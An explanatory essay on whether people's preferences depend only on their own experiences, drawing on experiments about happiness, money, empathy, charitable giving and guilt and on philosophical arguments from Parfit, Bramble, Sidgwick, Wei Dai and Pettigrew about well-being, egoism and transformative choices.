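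The students also rated how each option would affect 11 other aspects of their lives. Predicted happiness alone explained 38 percent of the variation in their choices, the 11 other aspects together explained 21 percent, and all 12 explained 41 percent. After a student's own happiness, the aspects that contributed most were a sense of purpose, control over life, the family's happiness and social status. The 11 other aspects mattered more in important decisions. For the choice between a passion and a practical career, including them raised the share of variation explained from 24 to 37 percent.

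Some of the disagreement came from asking the same people both questions. When separate groups answered only one question each, the average gap between the share who chose an option and the share who expected to be happier with it fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points. Careless answers don't explain the rest. Benjamin and colleagues surveyed 230 of the students twice to estimate how unreliable their ratings were, and the main results held after correcting for this. Only 7 percent of the students said that any disagreement between their answers was a mistake. Many explained that they had weighed their own happiness against that of family and friends, or short-lived happiness against long-term goals such as success at work.

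These results count against the theory that people choose whatever they expect to make them happiest. They are weaker evidence that people have world-based utility functions. A sense of purpose and a feeling of control are both experiences, so someone who gives up happiness for either could still have an experience-only function. A family's happiness is not one's own experience, but a student who makes her parents happy usually expects to see it, so her choice could also depend only on her own experiences.

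The legacy scenario is the most relevant to the question, because it offers impact and fame after the chooser's death. Eight percent of the students would choose the legacy although they expected to be happier with the income, which is what we would expect if they cared about what happens after they die. But about twice as many would take the income although they expected the legacy to make them happier.

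### Whether people choose money by mistake

*Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2010), an earlier version of the same paper, compared people's choices with how they expected those choices to make them feel. This allowed for a reply that a hedonist may make, that people are bad at predicting their feelings. If a man chooses a higher salary because he wrongly believes it will make him happy, his choice still agrees with his prediction. His kind of mistake therefore can't explain why another man chooses the salary while expecting to be less happy.

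The hedonist could say that the second man makes a different mistake. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues suggest that when people choose, they give too little weight to how they will feel and too much to things that seem rational to consider, such as the size of a payment. On this account, the second man knows that he would be happier with more sleep but gives that too little weight when he sees $140,000.

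Perez-Truglia and Rubião (2026), in *Is Money Overrated?*, tested what happens when people correct their predictions. On average, their respondents expected a 20 percent rise in their own income to raise their life satisfaction by 6.80 points on a 0-to-100 scale. American survey data and a study of lottery winners both suggest an effect of about 1 point. One likely reason is that people remember how good a raise felt at first and forget that the feeling faded.

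Half of the 2,775 respondents read this evidence. They then expected the rise in income to bring them 4.23 points, compared with 6.95 in the group that didn't read it. Next, all the respondents compared lower-paid jobs with higher-paid ones that required longer hours, a longer commute or less sleep. They gave their choice on a scale from 1 (definitely the lower-paid job) to 4 (definitely the higher-paid one), and used the same kind of scale to say which job would make them more satisfied with their lives.

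| | Which job they would choose | Which job would make them more satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Did not read the evidence | 2.39 | 2.30 |
| Read the evidence | 2.32 | 2.23 |

So people do choose money partly because they overestimate how satisfied it will make them, but the effect is small. Each point of expected satisfaction changed the choice score by about 0.03. If the effect stayed proportional, correcting the entire 5.8-point error would lower the score by only about 0.16.

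In both groups, people favoured the higher-paid job by 0.09 more when they chose than when they predicted their satisfaction. The evidence lowered both answers and left the difference unchanged. Perez-Truglia and Rubião designed the experiment to measure the effect of beliefs, not this small difference, so we shouldn't rely much on its exact size. But better predictions don't seem likely to remove it.

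They also asked about decisions that respondents were facing in their own lives. An AI interviewer questioned each person and summarized the decision as two options. One respondent was choosing between a well-paid career in law and a passion for the circus. For these decisions, the difference between choice and predicted satisfaction was larger, 0.16 without the evidence and 0.20 with it. A month later, 71.5 percent of those who returned had made their decision, and about three-quarters of these had chosen the option they originally preferred. These results make it less likely that the difference appears only in imaginary choices.

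We still don't know what these people wanted the money for. A father may want it for his children's education, and a single woman for the comfort of knowing she can pay her rent. Both might choose more money than would maximize their satisfaction, but only the father's reason is clearly about someone else.

### Helping when it is easy to leave

The psychologist C. Daniel Batson studied why people help others. His *empathy-altruism hypothesis* is that feeling for someone in need makes us want that person's welfare for its own sake. An alternative is that we find another person's suffering unpleasant to watch and help to stop the unpleasantness. If so, we should be just as willing to leave as to help when leaving is easier.

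In an experiment that Batson and colleagues published in 1981, 44 women watched another student, "Elaine", apparently receive electric shocks. Elaine was an actor on videotape. She reacted badly and explained that a childhood accident with an electric fence had made her sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked each observer whether she would take Elaine's place. Some observers knew they could leave after watching two of the ten rounds, while others would have to watch them all. To vary empathy, the experimenters told some observers that Elaine's values and interests were like their own, and others that hers were very different.

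| | Could leave after two rounds | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different from the observer | 2 of 11 offered to help | 7 of 11 |
| Elaine seemed similar to the observer | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

The women who found Elaine different mostly left when they could, as the alternative predicts, and only 2 of 11 offered to take the shocks. Of the women who found her similar, 10 of 11 offered even when they could have left. The groups were small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance.

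However, Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed in 1987 that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. If so, Elaine's observers would still have been sad after leaving the room. Cialdini's group told some participants that a drug, really a placebo, would keep their mood from changing for a while, which implied that helping couldn't improve it. Those who felt empathy then helped less. Batson's group replied with experiments in which participants expected something else to improve their mood soon, whether or not they helped. Anyone who only wanted to feel better could have waited, but those who felt more empathy still helped more. The two results conflict, and the placebo may have distracted participants from the person in need, but Batson's result is hard to explain if relief from sadness is the only motive for helping.

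Another suggestion is that people help in order to share the other person's joy at recovering. If so, they should be less willing to help when they will never hear how things turned out. In experiments published in 1991, Batson and colleagues told some participants that they would get news of the person they could help, and others that they wouldn't. Those who felt empathy were no less willing to help without news. In further experiments, participants learned that someone in trouble had a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance of improving, then chose whether to hear an update. People who wanted to share her joy should have been more interested in the update when good news was more likely, but those high in empathy didn't follow this pattern.

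The version without news resembles the case of the woman who posts medicine and never hears whether it arrived. But participants don't choose between her two futures, one in which the medicine arrives and one in which it doesn't. They choose whether to help. A participant who helps will believe that she has probably done some good, and one who refuses will know that she refused. A hedonist can therefore say that a participant who helps does so for the sake of the pleasanter belief.

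The remaining explanation is that people help for the pleasure of having been the one who helped. Batson's group tested this by telling some participants that the other person no longer needed their help. People high in empathy were about as pleased by this as when they had provided the relief themselves. They seem to have wanted the person to be safe, and it mattered less who was responsible. But the result doesn't show whether they helped in order to feel pleased.

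In 2009, Eric Stocks and colleagues tried to remove the later feelings. They told some participants that a training session would soon erase their memory of an appeal for help. Those who felt little empathy helped less when they expected to forget, while those who felt a lot helped either way. The experiment is close to the offer to kill and forget, with much smaller stakes. But it depends on participants believing that an hour in a psychology laboratory could erase a memory, and they might still have expected to feel guilty until then.

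### Giving when someone else has already given

Economists call the satisfaction a person gets from the act of giving *warm glow*. A donor who wants only warm glow doesn't care how much the recipient gets from other people, but a donor who cares about the recipient does, because a gift matters less to someone who already has enough.

Suppose a foundation spends $4 on books for a child, and a donor with $46 adds $20. The child gets $24 worth of books and the donor keeps $26. Now suppose $6 of the donor's money goes to the foundation to spend on the child. If the donor cares only about how many books the child gets and how much money is left over, the best gift is now $14, which leaves both amounts unchanged. The foundation's extra $6 has replaced, or *crowded out*, $6 of the donor's own giving. A donor who also enjoys giving would cut the gift by less than $6, because the foundation's spending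 doesn't provide that enjoyment, or warm glow.

Earlier experiments had usually measured crowding out at only one level of giving by others. In *Why Do People Give?* (2017), Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm, Lise Vesterlund and Huan Xie argued that this can be misleading, because a donor may be motivated by both concern for the child and the warm glow of giving. When the child has almost nothing, concern for the child can determine how much the donor gives, and crowding out will be nearly complete. Once other people have given a lot, the child needs the next book less, but the warm glow from buying it is as strong as before. The donor then cuts their own giving by less for each dollar that others add.

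They tested this with real money. Each participant could buy books for a particular child whose family had lost its home in a fire, adding to a fixed amount from a foundation. Crowding out was nearly complete when the foundation gave little and weaker when it gave more, as we would expect if donors have both motives. But warm glow was weak, and concern for how much the child received explained most of the giving.

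This is good evidence against the idea that the man at the collection box only wants to feel generous, but it doesn't show that his utility function is world-based. Economists call a donor a *pure altruist* if his choices depend on the total the child gets, whoever provides it. Adam Smith's man, who gets nothing from his neighbour's happiness but the pleasure of seeing it, would meet this definition. Books from the foundation would please him as much as books he had bought himself, so he would reduce his gift by the full $6. To tell him apart from someone who wants the child to have the books, we would need to know what he would do if he could get the same pleasure from a false report.

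### If people choose between feelings

In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (2024, revised 2025), Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky build the hedonist's view into their method by assuming that people are "mental statists", whose basic desires are all for their own sensations. In effect, they assume that everyone has an experience-only utility function. A person who divides money with a partner is then choosing between bundles of feelings, such as financial satisfaction with guilt or less money with pride. Bernheim and colleagues accept that this view leaves out anything she will never know about.

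They want to solve a problem that Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin illustrated with a woman called Norma. Norma always splits money equally with her friend because she would feel guilty if she kept it all. But she would be delighted if somebody else gave her everything. Anyone who watched her choose would think she wanted her friend to have half. Offering to decide for her wouldn't help, because she would feel just as guilty about accepting.

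Bernheim and colleagues looked for people like Norma by recruiting 2,800 people online to divide small sums with a partner. In some rounds the participant chose the division, and in others a computer did. After each round, participants rated their guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, sense of fairness and of unfairness, happiness and overall satisfaction. They also gave these ratings for the options they hadn't chosen.

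When sharing cost the participant $2 and gave the partner 50 cents, 32 percent shared. When it cost 50 cents and gave the partner $2, 83 percent did. Even when the cost stayed the same, people shared more often if the partner gained more, as they would if they cared about the partner. But they also felt prouder when they gave more, so pride could explain this too.

The rounds with the computer are better evidence for the hedonist. Participants felt much less guilty about an unequal division when the computer had chosen it. Bernheim and colleagues used people's choices to estimate how much weight they gave each feeling, then applied these weights to value the same division in both settings. Participants did better by this measure when the computer chose, especially if the division was unequal. Some who would have chosen to share would have been better off if the computer had assigned them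 the selfish option. If they had shared only because they wanted their partners to have the money, it shouldn't have mattered who made the decision.

In another set of rounds, participants could leave without their partner ever learning that there had been a choice. Many took $3 to leave, although they could have kept more by playing. Leaving makes sense for someone who would give up money to avoid feeling or looking selfish, but it makes little sense for someone who wants only to have the money or to let the partner have it.

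So guilt seems to explain much of the sharing, at least when the sums are small. But the method can't show that people care only about feelings, because it assumes this when it calculates how well off they are. Somebody might want to treat her partner fairly, and feel guilty only because she hasn't. She too would feel less guilty when the computer chose. But her desire would be about what she does, so a pill that removed the guilt wouldn't satisfy it.

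In a more direct test, Bernheim and colleagues checked whether people chose the more equal option more often than their feelings predicted, as they should have if they cared about their partners' money over and above those feelings. The researchers found almost no such tendency. An experience-only theory predicts this result, but so does a theory on which people care about their partners and their ratings reflect it. A participant who cares about her partner will rate an unequal division as unfair, and "unfair" describes the division at least as much as it describes a sensation. To tell the theories apart, the experimenters would have had to change what the partner received without changing how the participant expected to feel.

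Even assuming that only feelings count, people didn't just maximize happiness. Guilt, unfairness and financial satisfaction still helped predict their choices when their ratings for happiness and overall satisfaction stayed the same. A hedonist who accepts the method therefore has to say which feelings people pursue besides happiness.

### What a determined hedonist can still say

In *Unto Others* (1998), Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson conclude that Batson's experiments rule out several hedonist explanations but not hedonism itself. Whenever an experiment removes one reward, the hedonist can suggest another that it left in place. Sober and Wilson therefore use the example of parents to ask which kind of mind natural selection would have been more likely to produce.

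A parent who directly wants her child to be safe will act when she believes that the child is in danger. For a purely hedonistic parent to act, the belief must also cause her distress, and she must expect that helping the child will relieve it. Suppose that each parent notices 95 percent of dangers, and that each of the two extra steps works 98 percent of the time. The first parent responds to 95 percent of dangers and the second to about 91 percent (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.98). Over many generations, that difference could matter a great deal. The hedonistic parent might also find an easier way to relieve her distress, such as moving out of earshot. Sober and Wilson think the most reliable parent would care about both her child's safety and her own feelings, so that one desire could make up for a failure of the other.

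The philosopher Stephen Stich replied in 2007 that the hedonistic parent may be more reliable than this suggests. Sober and Wilson treat her expectation that helping will bring relief as an ordinary belief, which she could lose if she met evidence against it. But the expectation might be built into her brain so that evidence couldn't change it, in which case the extra steps might hardly ever fail.

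Evolution did rely on a feeling to make us protect our bodies. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, although they know what injuries are and presumably don't want them, so a direct desire to keep one's body whole is evidently not enough to protect it. If we evolved to look after our hands because injuries hurt, we might have evolved to look after our children because their suffering distresses us. The argument from evolution makes direct concern for others plausible, but it doesn't establish that we have it. It also applies more to parents than to people who help strangers.

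The hedonist can also point out that the sacrifices in the experiments are small: a few shocks, some of a student's time, a dollar or two. A faint feeling would be enough to make up for them, and participants might not notice it or be able to describe it, so better questionnaires can't rule it out. Larger sacrifices, such as that of the soldier on the grenade, are harder to explain this way.

But the hidden feeling must also be strong in the women who found Elaine similar and weak in those who found her different, even when both groups could leave. It must persist when the helper learns that nobody will report back, and shrink when a foundation has already bought the child's books. The simplest feeling that fits all this depends on how the helper expects the other person to fare. If the helper gets this feeling only after acting, and acts in order to get it, the hedonist may still be right.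 If she already feels it about each possible future while deciding, her utility function is world-based, like that of the soldier who was pleased by the thought of his friends surviving.

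## Reasons to count only experiences

Expected utility theory allows people to care about things outside their own experience, and many seem to do so. Someone could still decide to count only their own experiences, but they would have to accept both that only experiences are worth wanting and that they have no reason to care about any life except their own.

| | Experiences | Other facts |
|---|---|---|
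| About herself | An egoistic hedonist wants pleasure for herself | A novelist wants people to read her books after she dies |
| About anyone or anything | A utilitarian hedonist wants pleasure for everyone | A conservationist wants a forest to survive, even if nobody ever visits it |

Only the egoistic hedonist has a utility function that depends solely on her own experiences. The utilitarian hedonist agrees that only pleasure and pain matter, but she also cares about the pain of people she has never heard of. The novelist may be as self-centred as the egoist, but she wants to have readers she will never know about.

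An argument that only experiences matter therefore supports the left-hand column, and staying in the top row takes another argument.

### What can be good for you

The usual argument for counting only experiences is about well-being. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble (2016) defends the *experience requirement*, the claim that something can benefit or harm you only if it affects what your experiences are like. He feels that anything that doesn't affect your experiences fails to "touch" you in the way a benefit or harm must. Facts can still matter by causing experiences. For example, winning a Nobel Prize can improve your life on such a view because of the pleasure it brings (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

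The requirement doesn't imply that the experiences must be pleasant. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think clearly in torment than be euphoric and confused. Bramble assumes that if only experiences can benefit us, pleasure and pain are what count, but Freud's choice suggests that clear thinking might count too.

The best-known example in favour of the requirement is from Parfit's *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best* (1984). Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit hearing of it. If a life goes better whenever the person's desires are fulfilled, this recovery makes Parfit's life go better. He finds that implausible and rejects the theory. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* calls the case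 Parfit's "stranger on the train".

However, the reason the recovery does nothing for Parfit could be either that he never learns of it or that it isn't part of his life. Parfit describes a theory that fits the second explanation, the *Success Theory*, which counts only your desires about your own life. It excludes the stranger's recovery but includes some things you never find out about.

Parfit illustrates this with an exile who will never hear from his children again. On the Success Theory, the exile's life goes no worse if an avalanche kills one of them, however much he wanted the child to live. But his life does go worse if his children do badly because of how he raised them, for example if one can't find work because of the education his father chose and another becomes a petty thief. This is because he wanted to be a successful parent, though he experiences nothing of this failure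 either.

It can be hard to tell which desires are about your own life. The exile might say that he wants to live *the life of someone whose children do well*, in which case the avalanche would count again. Parfit jokingly replies that when he cuts his cheek while shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, but nothing has happened to Confucius. The avalanche likewise changes what is true of the exile without anything happening to him. The woman who posts medicine is a harder case. If she wanted to save somebody, the stranger's survival is partly her own success, so it might count as good for her under the Success Theory.

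### Deceived spouses and identical twins

Someone who accepts the experience requirement has to say that a wife whose husband secretly betrays her is no worse off if the betrayal never affects her experiences. Likewise, Kagan's businessman would be as well off with the family that only pretends to love him as with the loyal one.

Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, adapts a case from the philosopher Roger Crisp. Molly lives happily to 100. Neuropsychologists connect her twin, Polly, at birth to an experience machine that gives her exactly the experiences Molly has. This case removes more distractions, because nobody has to choose a life or worry about a malfunction. We only have to judge whether Molly's life was better for her than Polly's was for Polly.

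If Molly's life was better than Polly's, the experience requirement is false, but we still don't know what Polly lacked. Suppose both twins want to visit Japan. Molly goes, and Polly has an experience just like going. Polly's life may be worse because she never went to Japan, or because she falsely believes she did. Hawkins points out that philosophers have often overlooked the second possibility.

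If knowledge is part of what makes a life good, deception can harm the wife even if she never discovers it. But the stranger's recovery need not benefit Parfit if he never hears about it, because it adds nothing to his knowledge. We can therefore keep the usual judgements about both cases without accepting the experience requirement.

*Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* proposes a different compromise, in which getting what you want benefits you only if you are aware of getting it. This deals with the stranger, but Bramble's argument about fame shows that it doesn't meet his requirement either. A theory might say that a retired singer benefits from fame only while she is famous and enjoys it. If the public forgets her and nobody tells her, she can go on enjoying what she takes to be her fame. The theory then implies that she has lost a benefit, even though her experiences haven't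 changed. To meet the requirement, a theory has to treat her real fame as irrelevant except as a cause of her pleasure.

### Van Gogh's fame

Bramble realizes that many people don't share his feeling about what can benefit or harm us, so he gives an argument from death. If something could benefit or harm you without affecting your experiences, it could do so after you died. But nothing can benefit or harm you after you die. So nothing can benefit or harm you without affecting your experiences.

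To support the claim about death, Bramble describes artists such as Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson, who were lonely and ill and despaired because almost nobody appreciated their work. Both became very famous after they died. Bramble argues that if this fame had benefited them, we should conclude that their lives were not so unfortunate after all, but we still think they were.

Parfit draws a similar link between death and ignorance, but argues that it should lead a Success Theorist to the opposite conclusion. Suppose the exile's children do badly only after he dies. Parfit says his death only ensures that he will never know. If this would have made his life worse while he was alive and unaware of it, it still does when he is dead. A Success Theorist should therefore accept that events after death can make a life worse.

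So the argument depends on whether Van Gogh got anything from his fame. Suppose his life scored −50 without it and the fame added 10. At −40, his life would still have been very unfortunate, so our pity for him doesn't show that the fame added nothing. Bramble admits in a footnote that this keeps his argument from being decisive, but says we would need a principle to explain why benefits after death are always small.

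A desire theorist can explain why Van Gogh's posthumous success doesn't seem to make up for his unhappiness. If the size of a benefit depends on how much you wanted it, and people usually want health and company more than fame after death, then such fame will rarely compensate for a miserable life. Van Gogh's case is good evidence that posthumous success can't outweigh great unhappiness, but Bramble needs the much stronger claim that such success counts for nothing.

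### Wanting what does you no good

Suppose the experience requirement is true anyway. Write W(f) for how good future f is for the woman with the medicine. W then depends only on her experiences, so once she has posted the parcel, W is the same whether the stranger lives or dies. Her utility function can still be

U(f) = W(f) + 10 if the stranger lives

The requirement limits W, and her preferences can depend on more than W.

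Parfit's example relies on this difference. He wants the stranger to recover, even though he says he would not benefit from the recovery if he never heard of it. If people could want only their own experiences, he could not want this, and the theory he rejects would not have its implausible result. So the most famous example used to limit what can be good for you is about someone with a world-based utility function.

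The requirement also makes it easy to explain why the soldier on the grenade makes a sacrifice. He loses forty years of life and gets nothing in return, yet he prefers the future in which his friends live. If his well-being included everything he wanted, their survival might make dying better *for him*, and it would be odd to call his death a sacrifice.

Hawkins gives a less dramatic example. She would refuse to enter an experience machine because inside it she would never find out what happened to the people she loves. She thinks knowing is usually good for her, but she would want to know even if it weren't. So her refusal is compatible with the view that only experiences are good for her.

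To derive an experience-only utility function from the experience requirement, one must also assume *rational egoism*, the claim that a person should pursue only her own well-being.

### Why one's own

Henry Sidgwick thought egoism was reasonable. He argued that the difference between one person and another is real and fundamental, and that each person is concerned with the quality of their own life in a way that they aren't concerned with the quality of other people's. He didn't see how anyone could prove that this difference shouldn't determine what a person ultimately aims at. But he also thought it reasonable to aim at everyone's happiness, and he never found a satisfactory way to resolve the conflict. His argument makes egoism defensible, but it doesn't show that people who aren't egoists are irrational.

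Parfit's main reply, elsewhere in *Reasons and Persons*, is that egoism treats people and times differently. Suppose an egoist could accept a pain of 1 today to spare a stranger a pain of 5. She refuses because the stranger's pain isn't hers. But she thinks it would be irrational to refuse a pain of 1 at the dentist today that would spare her a pain of 5 next year. A man who cared only about the present could refuse even that pain, because the later one isn't happening now. Sidgwick had raised this problem himself.

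If the egoist tells this man that a pain matters equally whenever it happens, a utilitarian can tell her that it matters equally whoever feels it. If the egoist answers that reasons depend on who has them, the man can say that they also depend on when. And if our reasons depend on what we care about now, someone who now cares about a stranger has as good a reason to act as someone who cares about her own old age.

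The egoist will say that next year's patient is *her*, and that this justifies treating the patient differently from a stranger. Parfit replies that her connections to that patient, such as memories, plans and character, come in degrees and weaken over the decades. He doubts that such connections can justify giving full weight to her distant future and none to the stranger.

None of this forces the egoist to change her view. She can say that she simply cares about her whole life and nobody else's. But she then has a preference like the conservationist's preference for a forest, and can't claim that reason requires everyone to have such a preference.

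### Which person is you

The word "own" also creates a problem for the experience-only formula, U(f) = V(e(f)), because we must be able to tell from f whose experiences e(f) describes.

Suppose two patients wake in identical hospital rooms with the same memories, and a surgeon is about to perform a painful operation on the one in Room 1. You are one of them. You could have a complete description of the hospital and still not know whether you were about to be in pain. An egoist's utility function, V(e(f, i)), therefore depends on both a future f and her position i in it. A utilitarian hedonist adds up the pleasures and pains of both patients, so she doesn't need to know which one she is.

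Wei Dai raises a related problem in *Where do selfish values come from?*, a post on LessWrong. People apparently care about themselves more than about others, but nobody is born with a detailed self-description in their brain that could tell them whom to favour. He lists three ways to design a selfish agent:

- Its utility depends only on its perceptions, as AIXI's does.
- Its utility depends on the world, and its designer includes a detailed description of the agent to be favoured.
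- It starts by caring about everyone, and each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

Wei Dai rules out the design with a built-in description for newborn humans. The other two designs can lead an agent to disagree with its later self. In a case he gives in the comments, you are about to be copied, and afterwards one copy will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. If you think you are equally likely to become either copy, then before the copying the first option is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to you and the second is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, so you want the chooser to pick the second. After the copying, a selfish chooser would get 1 unit from the first option and 0 from the second, so it picks the first. Knowing this, you would want to change your values before the copying to stop being selfish in this way.

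A commenter suggested that a selfish agent needs only a way to point to itself. A computer can find data by its position in a file, without a description of the data, as long as the position and the file stay on the same machine. Similarly, your brain can care about whoever it belongs to. Another commenter thought there was no mystery, since you are "only plumbed into your own nervous system" and feel only your own pains.

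Pointing explains how an ordinary person can be selfish, and it solves the hospital case, since you can care about the patient in *this* room before you know its number. It doesn't solve the copying case, because each copy's brain points at a different person. People who expect never to be copied can ignore this problem, but it counts against the idea that selfishness is the simple starting point and only concern for others needs explaining. Wei Dai concludes only that selfishness may raise as many difficult philosophical problems as altruism.

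### Experiences you have never had

Anyone who counts only her own experiences also has to score them in advance, and some may be unlike anything she has known. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that you can't score experiences like these, such as becoming a parent, in the ordinary way, because you can learn what they are like only by having them. Pettigrew accepts the problem in *Transformative experience and decision theory* and proposes a solution.

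He starts with Vegemite, which he has never eaten. Somebody offers him a bet on a coin toss, where he gets Vegemite on toast if it lands heads and loses £1 if it lands tails. He knows how much he minds losing £1 but not the utility of the toast, so he can't calculate the bet's expected utility.

Pettigrew's solution is to treat his own utility function as another uncertain fact about the world. He lists the utilities that the toast might have for him, gives each a probability, and averages them. Suppose losing £1 is worth −1, refusing the bet is worth 0, and the toast is worth 4 if he turns out to like Vegemite and −2 if he doesn't. If he thinks there is a 0.3 chance that he would like it, then

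EU(toast) = 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × (−2) = −0.2

EU(bet) = 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.6

He should refuse. Accepting would be better only if he thought he was more likely than not to enjoy the toast. He doesn't have to imagine the taste to work this out.

The numbers do have to be on a common scale. A utility of 4 for the toast has to mean that, if he liked it, he would value it as much as something familiar he scores at 4. He can't check this by imagining the toast, but other people can tell him what they would give up for it.

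For parenthood, Pettigrew imagines a survey in which 70 percent of people assign a high utility to being a parent and 30 percent a low one. Suppose the high utility is 10, the low one is −5, and staying childless is worth 4. A woman who has no other evidence and takes 0.7 as her own probability gets

EU(adopt) = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5

so she should adopt. The break-even probability is 0.6, which makes the survey's accuracy important.

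Paul objects that such a decision isn't authentic, because we want to choose by examining our own preferences and this woman seems to be letting strangers decide for her. Pettigrew replies that she is using their answers as evidence about herself. If she learned that the people in the survey had completely different tastes from hers in everything else, she would stop relying on the 0.7, whereas someone who merely deferred to the majority would have no reason to stop. That seems a good reply, though the evidence may still be poor, since people who regret having children may not admit it in a survey.

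Becoming a parent might also change what she values. Pettigrew would then score each future by a weighted sum of how much she values it at different times. Suppose she now values a life with the child at 4 and one without at 6, because she would see less of her friends. If she adopts, she will come to value the life with the child at 9, and if she doesn't, her values will stay as they are. With weight β on her present values and 1 − β on her later ones,

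U(adopt) = 4β + 9(1 − β) = 9 − 5β

U(don't adopt) = 6β + 6(1 − β) = 6

She should adopt if β is below 0.6. Pettigrew doesn't know what rationality requires of the weights. Someone who gives little weight to values unlike their present ones may reject a life they would have been right to choose. But giving such values a lot of weight might require a left-wing voter who expects to become right-wing to vote partly for policies he now opposes.

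A world-based utility function doesn't remove these difficulties, because its inputs can include the same unfamiliar experiences. But it also lets a person base her choice on things other than her own experiences. Paul allows that someone could rationally choose parenthood because she wanted an heir, for example, without knowing what being a parent would be like. Suppose the woman in the survey example also wants the child to have a home, and gives that a score of 3. Adopting then has the higher expected utility if her chance of enjoying parenthood is above 0.4, instead of 0.6.
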